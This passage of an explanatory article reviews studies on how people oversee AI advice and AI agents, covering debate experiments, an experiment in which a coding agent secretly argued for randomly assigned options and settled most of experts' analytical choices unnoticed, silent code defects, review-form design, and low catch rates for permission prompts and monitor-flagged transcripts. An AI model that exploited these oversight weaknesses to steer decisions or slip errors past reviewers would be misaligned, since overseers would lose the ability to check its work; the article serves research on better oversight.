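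When the model's top answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, raters who chose from the list rarely picked the right one. They did so 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred.

Shi and colleagues had tried to prevent this by showing the candidates in random order and hiding the model's confidence, but the rationales could still reveal the model's preference. In one conversation, an AI assistant gave an answer that presumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. The rationale for "not deceptive" stated without hedging that the assistant's reply was truthful, while the rationale for "deceptive" began with "one could argue". Two of the three raters who saw the candidate list chose "not deceptive", the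 answer in which the model's hidden confidence was 95%.

When questions about cultural knowledge were split into smaller ones, the model answered 96% of the smaller questions and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. Raters mostly reviewed its answers instead of answering the parts it was unsure about. On one question about two chatbot replies, the smaller questions included which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and the model had already answered "Option B" to both. All three raters who saw those answers chose B, while all three unaided raters chose the other reply, which was correct.

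Splitting a task can also create errors that the model would not have made. In one case, raters had to name a Danish film director born a given number of years after two other people. The model's final answer was right, but raters saw only its answers to the smaller questions. The three raters each started from a different pre-filled fact and chose a different wrong director.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational because they collected each condition in a separate study and can't confirm from their records that they assigned raters at random. They also sorted the questions by whether a model answering alone was right, but that model's answers didn't always match the advice raters saw. On two of the eight sets of questions, the model answering alone could search the web and the one advising raters could not. The effects also varied widely. Both forms of help raised accuracy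 by over 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, while candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions.

### Were the options presented as equals?

Recchia's participants and Shi's raters both saw reasons for more than one answer, but only Recchia's participants seem to have caught more errors as a result. The results differ partly because the studies used different comparison groups. Recchia and colleagues compared people who read two arguments and questioned a model with people who only questioned the model. Shi and colleagues compared people who had help with people who had none. Both results could be right, since seeing both sides could be better than ordinary AI advice and still worse than no advice.

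The materials also differed in a way that probably matters. In Recchia's study, a model wrote one argument in favour of each answer. In Shi's, a model listed its most likely answers and gave a rationale for each, which could be strong for its top answer and weak for the rest. Hiding the order and the confidence scores did not make the options equal, because readers could still infer from the wording which answer the model ranked first.

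Two other differences may have contributed. Recchia's participants recorded their own answer before they saw any arguments, as in a judgment-first procedure. They also spent a median of about seven minutes on each question, while one rater who judged the gender conversation with a candidate list took nine seconds. None of these studies isolated the effect of balance, which would require showing the same options with equal and unequal arguments while keeping everything else the same.

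A simpler way to avoid unequal arguments is to leave out the AI's verdict. Shi and colleagues cite *Human-AI Complementarity*, a fact-checking study in which raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. That result fits the emergency experiment, in which a biased AI influenced decisions when it recommended an action but not when it only flagged features of the case.

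### Debate

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Irving and others proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems with more knowledge than their supervisors, on the theory that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. It is designed to give both answers equal treatment, and each side can attack the other's argument. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is correct about half the time.

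Early results with human judges were mixed. In 2022, Parrish and others found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they could not read in full. In 2023, Michael and others found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. GPT-4o, with access to relevant sources, played both the debaters and the single adviser, and participants could ask questions. Combining the published subgroup results gives separate accuracy figures for right and wrong advice.

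| | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, arguing for the right answer | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Single adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |

When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, people lost more than a third of the right answers they had started with. After a debate, in which one side also argued for the wrong answer, they were more accurate than before. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was clear for people with mainstream views (71.1% against 55.9%) but not statistically significant for sceptics (69.0% against 64.3%).

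Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, repeated the comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known facts about science and technology. Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people who questioned a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. About a fifth of each group switched from a wrong answer to the right one, but 22.5% of those with a single adviser switched from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 4.3% of those who read a debate. The single adviser nevertheless raised confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

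The debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing. The nine-point difference in final accuracy between the two groups could be due to chance, and 57.6% is a weak result on questions with two answers. Combining several people's judgments seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues formed groups of three after the fact from people who had read the same debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Live discussion among participants after a debate did not improve accuracy further.

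### What equal treatment costs

Arguing equally well for both answers discards useful information if the AI can usually identify the right one. The single advisers in these experiments argued for the wrong answer about half the time, far more often than a good model's own answers would be wrong. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test with human judges in which a method of arguing both sides beat a modern model that argued only for its own answer.

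Rahman's figures give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose the AI is right about 90 of 100 claims, and people respond to a single adviser and to a debate as they did in that experiment.

| | Single adviser | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct where the AI is right (90 claims) | 75.5 | 63.1 |
| Correct where the AI is wrong (10 claims) | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Accuracy over all 100 claims | 79.3% | 70.1% |

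With the debate, people catch about three more errors than with the single adviser but lose about twelve right answers, so the debate is worthwhile only if missing an error is nearly four times as harmful as losing a right answer. People are more accurate overall with the single adviser once it is right more than about 70% of the time. They would probably defer more to an adviser they knew to be reliable, which would increase both its advantage on right answers and the number of errors they miss.

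An AI critic loses less of this information because it keeps the AI's answer and only looks for faults in it. Shi and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by McAleese and others of CriticGPT, a model that criticises another model's work. CriticGPT improved people's performance, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. The research questions that GPT-4 wrote for Recchia's freelancers had a similar purpose and did not help, perhaps because so many of the questions were poor.

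In all the debates and paired arguments above, the question had two possible answers and one side always argued for the right one. A list of three candidates may not include the right answer, and if both sides of a debate are wrong, the judge can only choose the wrong answer that was argued better. For example, if an agent recommends one of twelve builders, its opponent could argue for a second builder when a third is the best choice. The opponent could instead argue that the recommendation should not go ahead. That question has only two answers, but the reviewer would still have to find the better builder.

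## How people review the work of AI agents

An AI agent that recommends one of twelve builders first makes many other decisions, such as which bids are complete enough to consider, how to weigh a low price against a long guarantee, and what to do about a quote that leaves out the scaffolding. The reviewer receives a name, a price and a page of reasons. A reviewer who approves the recommendation also approves all the earlier decisions, including any that the page leaves out.

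Experiments from 2026 suggest that experts often leave important decisions to AI agents, and that people can miss serious errors in an agent's work while feeling confident about it. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the expert still makes those decisions, while the agent writes the code, runs the numbers and offers advice.

### From one answer to many decisions

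*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of a computational biology laboratory, points out that giving an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal. If the agent's actions drift from what the user wanted, it may alter data, delete files or misallocate resources. Agents also work fast and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread.

An agent that makes ten decisions while writing a report, each between two reasonable options, could produce 1,024 versions of it. A reviewer with an 80% chance of agreeing with each decision would agree with all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10). The reviewer sees only one version and can't tell from it how different the others would have been.

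Plain errors also add up over many steps. If an agent gets each of 20 independent steps right 99% of the time, about 18% of its reports contain at least one error. A reviewer who judges the agent by its individual steps will overestimate how reliable its reports are and see little reason to check them. If a report contains one error, a reviewer who checks one step at random will find it only one time in 20.

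Some of an agent's hidden decisions can reverse its conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents opposing prior beliefs and had them answer the same question from the same data, in fields from political science to biology. The agents often reached opposing conclusions, although nobody had asked them for a particular result. After exploring the data, they tended to choose a final analysis that fitted the belief they had been given.

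*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found that giving two coding agents an anti-immigration belief barely changed their estimates. The average moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, whereas human researchers' estimates had shifted with their views.

Results may differ partly because some agents have more discretion than others. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed identical numbers that the task described as the effect of either alcohol or a vaccine on disease. How often they reached a given conclusion differed by 88 percentage points between the two descriptions. The gap fell to 72 points when the task stated exactly which effect to estimate, and to 54 when it also identified the variables measured after exposure, which could distort that estimate. Even a user who specifies the right analysis may therefore get a conclusion that depends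 on how they described the subject.

A reviewer who did not follow an agent's work has to reconstruct it, because the conclusion alone doesn't show what the agent did or whether the evidence supports it. The research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists about using agents. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* explains that someone who hands a data analysis to an agent needs to know which methods it used, which files it accessed and whether the results can be reproduced. For a literature review, they need to know whether the agent overlooked conflicting evidence or made claims that the cited papers don't support.

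In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took the same data science hiring test with the same agent, thinking aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more of the test to the agent completed more of it, but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but more often split the task into parts and examined what the agent produced. People who delegated more may have been less able to do the task themselves, so the study doesn't show that delegation caused the invalid solutions.

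Overreliance is also hard to measure. The catch rate can only be calculated from cases in which the AI's answer is known to be wrong, but many of an agent's decisions have two defensible options. A person who accepts the agent's choice in such a case has not accepted a wrong answer, but may still not have made a decision of their own.

### A coin flip chooses the agent's side

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Anthropic, October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured an agent's influence on people's decisions without needing to know which options were correct. They had the agent favour a randomly chosen option at each decision, then counted how often people chose the same one. If the agent had no influence, people would choose its option about half the time.

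Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for a voluntary advisory service. The board was deciding whether to expand the service or end it, and would continue it only if it raised farm productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board had not defined productivity. The analysts submitted an estimate and a recommendation.

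The agent had secret instructions to favour a particular side on each decision. When the analysis reached that decision, the agent was to raise its preferred option and make the best honest case for it. It was not allowed to invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could abandon its side if the data clearly contradicted it. No participant guessed that the agent had been assigned a side.

Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts followed the agent 86% of the time. A Chinese account of the study, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), gives the figures for each decision.

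| Decision | The two options | Followed the agent's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or larger producers count more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time, or compare levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Farms that signed up, or the whole membership | 81% |

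The 86% includes decisions on which the analyst would have chosen the same option anyway. Suppose the agent's side settles a share f of decisions and has no effect on the rest. The rest still match its side half the time by chance, so

0.86 = f + (1 − f) ÷ 2

which gives f = 0.72. Herdağdelen and colleagues' own estimate of the effect is also 72 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 60 to 83. On this reading, the coin flip settled nearly three quarters of the analytical decisions.

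The fifth coin flip, which set the agent's side on the final recommendation, had a smaller effect. When the agent favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it opposed it. The registered estimate of this difference was 17 points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent's side also did not significantly increase how often analysts made a recommendation that conflicted with their own estimate (23 points, p = 0.110). The researchers think analysts based their recommendations largely on whether their own estimates reached the board's threshold.

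But the estimate depended on the four earlier decisions, each of which could move it by several percentage points. In an exploratory analysis, knowing which side the agent had been assigned on each of those decisions was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A reviewer who examined only the step from estimate to recommendation would therefore have missed most of the agent's influence.

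### Why the analysts went along

According to a German account, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent gave its side on 77% of decisions before the analysts had stated a view. On 39%, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, so its argument could anchor the analysts' judgment with no counterargument to offset it.

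Having a view first did not protect the analysts much. In the 38 cases where they stated a preference before the agent gave its own, they switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. 新智元 describes one analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code and then argued for a different choice on two of the decisions, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in a single line.

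By contrast, the veterinary radiologists who made a provisional reading first almost never changed it. One likely reason is that their program gave only findings and confidence scores, while the analysts' agent gave arguments for its advice and could reply to objections. The analysts also had less reason to resist, because both options were defensible and they knew the methods but not farming. Having people make their own judgment first may protect less against overreliance when their preference is mild and the AI can argue.

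An analyst with no strong view could reasonably take a well-argued suggestion, and following the agent was not overreliance in the sense of accepting wrong advice. But a coin flip had mostly decided how to measure productivity, while the cooperative's board would have believed it was getting an expert's judgment.

The analysts' own accounts would not have corrected that belief. After the task, they explained each decision without access to the conversation. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Of the analysts, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

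Some of this is less alarming than it sounds, because the analysts were asked why they had chosen one option over the other, not where they got the idea, and people naturally repeat arguments they find convincing. Herdağdelen and colleagues say they can't tell whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. Either way, someone reading the explanations would have had little chance of noticing how much came from the agent.

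### How far the result carries over

Unlike ordinary agents, the agent had explicit instructions to advocate. An agent that merely picked an option and explained it briefly might persuade fewer people to abandon their own view, but it could also settle more decisions without anyone noticing there was a choice to make. Ordinary agents do have preferences, though. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned sides, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

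The experiment also used a single task with synthetic data, and almost a third of the analysts had worked in analysis for two years or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing its results, so the delay matters most for borderline results, such as the one on the final recommendation, and matters little for the 72-point effect, whose interval starts at 60.

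The agent's influence did not reliably vary with analysts' research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI, according to a Chinese news report on the study, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). With 50 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Eleven other analysts chose to do the task without AI. Six of them made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who had the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with the agent. Because the 11 chose to work without AI, they may have differed from the others in ways that affected their results. Still, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that banning agents from such work could increase errors and slow analysts down.

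The agent therefore seems to have reduced the errors that a reviewer could identify, while deciding most of the questions that had no right answer. A reviewer who only looks for mistakes will find less to object to. Turner (2026), a data scientist, similarly writes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that an analysis can have correct code and calculations and still depend heavily on judgment calls that its author barely considered.

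The influence could also make agreement between experts misleading. Suppose two analysts use agents that favour the same options, and each follows the agent 86% of the time, independently of the other. They will agree about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Without agents, they would agree half the time if they chose independently between two equally popular options. Someone who asked for a second opinion might take the agreement as confirmation.

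### Silent defects in code

Programming allows a clearer test of review, because researchers can plant an error and see whether people find it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function directly into the file. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it or question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could submit it.

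The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it contained a visible failure, which made the checks fail and came with a comment describing it. In the last two, it contained a silent defect, an error that the available checks miss and a person can find only by reading the code, thinking through the requirements or running a targeted test. One task was to add up a member's charges while treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. Code for such a task can handle ordinary cases but break a less obvious rule.

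The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants still fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Nobody wrote the functions without the agent, so the study has no unaided baseline.

| Group of tasks or people | Silent defects fixed |
| --- | --- |
| First round of three tasks | 10 of 36 (28%) |
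| Second round of three tasks | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Beginners in Python (6 people) | 17% |
| Intermediate programmers (23 people) | 39% |
| Advanced programmers (7 people) | 57% |
| Task immediately after a visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| One correct task in between | 1 of 11 (9%) |

Some defects were much harder to find than others, with catch rates ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Skill in Python helped, but people who often handed multi-step tasks to AI agents were no better at finding the defects and no more thorough.

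Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out, and the catch rate then nearly doubled. Every participant received this feedback, so the study can't separate its effect from that of practice. The result is still promising, and it agrees with Shaw and Nave's finding that people given pay and feedback rejected more wrong answers from a chatbot.

A visible failure had a much weaker effect. Dissanayake and colleagues expected it to make people more careful, especially on the next task. Overall, people caught silent defects at about the same rate before and after a visible failure. A difference appeared only when the researchers separated the tasks by timing. People caught 50% of silent defects immediately after the failure, but 9% when one correct task came in between.

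People may check more carefully after a failure and relax again after a single success. In the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it", and another described checking less once the system seemed to be doing a good job. But forgetting the failure should only return people to the catch rate of those who had not yet seen one in that round, which was about 39%, and 9% is far below that. The 9% also comes from 11 tasks by six people. The difference between the two timings was statistically significant (p = .046) and remained so after adjusting for task difficulty, but the exact figures could change a great deal in a larger study.

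The experiment gives stronger evidence about how people review work that appears correct. People readily noticed defects that made the checks fail. When the checks passed despite a defect, some people did only generic tests, some never produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and some saw such evidence but misread it. As automatic checks improve, they will stop more of the visible failures before anyone reviews the work. Reviewers will then see fewer failures, and the remaining defects will mostly be silent ones that are harder to catch.

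### Forcing questions about an agent's plan

Many agents first produce a plan that lists the steps they propose to take. Reviewing the plan should take less effort than reviewing the finished work, and it lets a person object to the approach before reading a polished draft that follows it. But people can accept a coherent plan as uncritically as any other AI advice.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would help. Their 214 participants did writing tasks based on long source material, such as a set of product reviews. When participants clicked a button, an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Three of the four groups had to answer short questions about the plan before reviewing the draft. Everyone then judged whether the draft was ready and gave follow-up instructions.

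The questions are cognitive forcing functions. Researchers usually describe these by what happens on the screen, such as a delay or a request for a reason. Ghosh and colleagues chose their questions by the kind of thinking each was meant to produce, using a framework by the psychologist Diane Halpern. The last column below contains invented questions about a plan that ranks complaints in product reviews by how often they appear.

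| Group | What participants had to consider | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No questions | Nothing extra | |
| Assumptions | What the plan takes for granted | Does the plan assume that the most common complaints are the most serious? |
| What if | How the result would change if a key step were different | What would change if the plan ranked complaints by severity? |
| Both | Assumptions, then what if | Both questions in turn |

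Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing cognitive load, the mental effort the task demanded. Answering what-if questions as well did not add to the benefit, and the researchers warn that combining forcing functions may even do harm. Participants, however, thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

The two examples in the table suggest why the assumption questions may have worked better, though this is a guess. A question about assumptions directs the reviewer to something that could be wrong with the current plan. Imagining another plan in response to a what-if question may be more interesting and feel more like critical thinking, without revealing whether the current plan is sound. People who have to answer both kinds may become impatient to get to the draft.

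People's habits of thinking and familiarity with generative AI affected how likely they were to revise their judgment of the AI's work, but overreliance depended mainly on which questions they had to answer. Designers can change those questions more easily than they can change the reviewers.

The result also helps explain why some earlier forcing functions worked poorly. For example, the research questions GPT-4 wrote for Recchia's freelancers did not help them catch errors, and many of the questions were poor. Making people stop and answer a question may matter less than asking about the part of the work that is likely to be wrong.

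Writing tasks have no single correct draft, so measuring overreliance in them requires someone to judge which drafts were not ready. The questions also cover only the plan. An agent can follow a sound plan badly or depart from it halfway through, and a reviewer who has approved the plan may feel that the main checking is done. Reviewing only the first plan would have changed little for either the analysts' agent or the coding agent, because the analysts' decisions came up during the work and the silent defects were in the code.

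### What confidence and a signature show

Reviewers' confidence was almost useless for identifying work that needed further review. In the programming experiment, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they missed the silent defect. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Seeing their first results barely lowered their confidence.

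Analysts who followed the agent on all four decisions were also about as confident in the recommendation as those who departed from it at least once. Their average ratings were 71 and 73 out of 100, respectively, where 100 meant that they would stake their professional reputation on it.

People also misjudged what had helped them. The analysts mostly left the agent out of their explanations, and Ghosh's participants preferred the less effective questions. An institution that chooses safeguards based on which ones reviewers say are most useful could easily choose the wrong one. Turner similarly concludes that asking people to disclose how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

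Visible activity is also weak evidence of careful review. In the programming experiment, typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish the defects that people fixed from those they missed, and heart rate and eye movements did not do so reliably. People who fixed a silent defect spent more of the task not typing than people who missed one (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. One interviewed user said that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if it consisted of replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

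The time spent on a task was a stronger sign of whether participants found the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they found it and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. But some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code, so a longer review isn't necessarily a better one. People could also sit through a required minimum review time without thinking, as they can with a 30-second delay.

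A signature on a report is supposed to show that someone has exercised independent judgment. KIberblick reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues regard it as increasingly weak evidence of that. The programming experiment gives a rough idea of how weak it can be for plain errors. If ten of every 100 pieces of an agent's work contain a silent defect and reviewers fix 39% of them, about six of every 100 signed pieces still contain one. Review has lowered the risk from 10% to about 6%, but anyone who assumes that a signed report has been properly checked will put it close to zero. The signature is even weaker evidence for a decision with two defensible options, because the analysts usually signed whichever option the coin toss had selected.

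Dissanayake and colleagues also asked participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and the answers were somewhat informative. People used the rating scale differently, so ratings from different people could not be reliably compared. But when a person reported being more thorough than usual, they had generally spent more time and run more tests. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. Participants had nothing to gain from exaggerating their ratings, but reviewers would if their employer used the ratings to judge them.

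## Designing a review step for agent reports

If an institution wants a signature on an agent's report to mean that someone has checked the report, it has to decide what reviewers must do before they sign and how much of their time it will pay for.

Suppose a hospital group uses AI agents to compare suppliers, and the agents write 200 recommendations a week. One report recommends buying next year's examination gloves from a new supplier, Alder, instead of the current one, Birch. The agent scored both firms out of 100 on price and on delivery, and gave price 70% of the weight in the total.

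| | Price score | Delivery score | Total if price counts 70% | Total if price counts 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | 90 | 60 | 81 | 78 |
| Birch | 70 | 95 | 77.5 | 80 |

The hospital never told the agent how much price should count, so the agent's choice of 70% determined the result. The report also has two faults the reviewer doesn't know about. Alder's price leaves out a delivery charge, and its delivery score covers only five months of orders.

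### Four safeguards applied to one report

Before opening the report, the reviewer fills in a short form about the decisions most likely to determine the result, such as how much weight to give price and which bidders to compare. "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. If the reviewer gives price a weight of 50%, the screen can then show that the agent gave it 70% and that the difference changes the winner. This takes far less time than comparing the bids from scratch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this step pre-commitment and adds that it leaves a record for later audits.

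If the agent writes the form, it may leave out decisions that it never treated as open. The purchasing office can avoid this by writing one form for all supplier recommendations. The office can also have the agent repeat the analysis with each decision reversed in turn. For four decisions with two options each, this takes four extra runs, while testing every other combination takes 15. However, reversing one decision at a time won't reveal a result that flips only when two change together. The form should also require a reason whenever the reviewer changes an earlier answer, because the analysts in the farming experiment often gave up a stated preference once their agent argued against it.

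Each figure in the report should link to the record behind it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sets a demanding standard for checking: "Verification must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance." No check can literally meet this standard, because approving a report unchecked takes only one click, but a good link can cut a check from minutes to seconds. For example, "Alder delivered 17 of 20 orders on time" could link to the 20 delivery records, and the reviewer would see at once that they go back only five months.

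Links can't help with something the report omits, such as Alder's delivery charge. Omissions seem to be hard for AI reviewers too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. The reviewer's form therefore needs a line for each item a sound recommendation contains, including delivery charges and the names of excluded bidders.

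A review screen that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions may raise reviewers' confidence more than their accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested such a screen in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

A second agent can write the best case for each supplier, from the same bids and at the same length, so that the reviewer considers Birch fairly. The reviewer reads both cases before learning which supplier the first agent chose. Hiding the choice for a few minutes matters because raters in earlier experiments could tell from the wording which answer a model favoured.

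The agent should note each doubt beside the finding it affects, because a general warning at the end of the report gives the reviewer nothing specific to follow up. For example, it could note beside Alder's delivery score that the score covers five months, while Birch's covers three years.

| Safeguard | What the agent supplies | What the reviewer does | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior view | Its choice on each decision, hidden at first | Fills in the form, then compares | 3 |
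| Checkable claims | A link from each figure to its source | Opens the sources for the figures that matter most | 6 |
| Case for the rejected option | Equal cases for both suppliers | Reads both | 4 |
| Marked doubts | A note beside each doubtful figure | Follows up the notes | 2 |

The times are invented, and no experiment has tested the whole procedure. The benefits of its parts may not add together, since people who answered two kinds of question about an agent's plan did no better than people who answered only the more effective kind.

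### What a 15-minute check costs

Suppose that 10 of the week's 200 reports are wrong. With a quick read, reviewers have a catch rate of 0.2, so they stop two of the ten. The 15-minute check raises the catch rate to 0.5. The hours of checking needed to catch one more error are then

time per check ÷ (share of reports that are wrong × gain in catch rate)

For all 200 reports, this is 0.25 ÷ (0.05 × 0.3), or about 17 hours. If the hospital can pick out the 40 riskiest reports and these contain six of the errors, 15% of them are wrong and the figure falls to about 5.6 hours.

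| Reports that get the full check | Hours per week | Errors caught, out of 10 | Hours per extra error caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2.0 | |
| 40 at random | 10 | 2.6 | 17 |
| The 40 riskiest | 10 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| All 200 | 50 | 5.0 | 17 |

Checking the less risky reports catches fewer errors per hour than the average for all 200. After the 40 riskiest, checking the other 160 takes another 40 hours and catches only 1.2 more errors, or about one every 33 hours. If a reviewer's time costs £60 an hour, catching an error costs about £330 among the riskiest reports and £2,000 among the rest. A mistake in a year's glove contract could easily cost more than £2,000, but one in an order for pens would not.

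Checks can also make reviewers reject sound reports. If the full check leads them to reject an extra 5% of the sound reports they check, the hospital loses 9.5 sound recommendations a week by checking every report, compared with 1.7 by checking only the 40 riskiest.

### Choosing which reports to check

Selective review needs a risk signal, meaning a score or warning that ranks reports by how likely they are to be wrong. In the example, a fifth of the reports contain 60% of the errors. A signal that only sorts reports into these two groups has an AUROC of about 0.71. That is within the range found for the agents that analysed satellite data, so the assumption is realistic for some agents and optimistic for others.

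A better signal of which reports need review can save a lot of work even if the agent is no more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. For 200 reports a week, at 15 minutes per review, that difference would be nearly five hours.

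The hospital should also rank reports by what an error would cost. A £2 million contract with a 2% chance of being entirely wasted has an expected loss of £40,000, while a £5,000 order with a 20% chance has an expected loss of £1,000. A ranking based only on confidence would put the £5,000 order first.

Selection leaves four errors among the 160 reports that get a quick read, probably ones that the agent made with high confidence. If all the agents read the same outdated price list, for example, dozens of reports could be wrong without any warning. The absence of a warning may also reassure reviewers. If their catch rate on these reports drops from 0.2 to 0.05, selective review catches 1.2 more errors a week than quick reads alone, instead of 1.8.

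Someone or something also has to rank the reports. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a dilemma for any filter that judges content: an AI filter can make the same kind of mistake it is meant to catch, while filtering by hand uses up the time it is meant to save. At two minutes per report, a person would need almost seven of the ten hours the hospital set aside for checking just to sort 200 reports.

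A partial remedy is to add some randomly chosen reports to the review. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes automated checks for all of an agent's results, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full review of high-stakes claims. Reviewing ten random reports a week from the 160 unflagged ones would take two and a half hours and catch very few errors, since the sample would contain an error only about one week in four. Over a year, however, the samples would provide a rough estimate of how many errors the risk signal misses.

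AI companies already review their own agents far more selectively than this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) uses Anthropic's published figures. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week as potentially harmful, and people review about 50 of them after further automated filtering. Spending 15 minutes on every flagged transcript would take 25,000 hours, or a full working week for 625 people. The reviewers look for harmful behaviour and don't approve each piece of work, so the figures aren't a catch rate. But the value of their review depends almost entirely on how well the AI filters choose the 50. Pistillo and colleagues argue that such volumes force companies either to approve work without real scrutiny or to hand more of the review to AI.

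### Workload and habit

Reviewers who approve requests all day may stop reading them. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, in which the coding agent asks to run a command or change a file, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve those too. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

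An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Testers rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, so a person and the automated check together would have stopped 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default in its own product. The testers' own code wasn't at stake, which may have made them less careful, although they knew they were being evaluated. People who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. Even with these caveats, the catch rate was too low for prompt-by-prompt approval to look like a strong safeguard.

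Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Some of them surely changed their minds about what they wanted, so this isn't a catch rate either. Still, it suggests that people give more thought to one decision about a whole task than to a small one late in a long series. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together, and a supplier recommendation already takes this form.

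People also find ways to remove a step that annoys them. In June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that approved certain commands in advance, and most of those rules in effect allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the approval prompts switched off. The hospital's reviewers can't switch off their form, but they could give the same answers every week.

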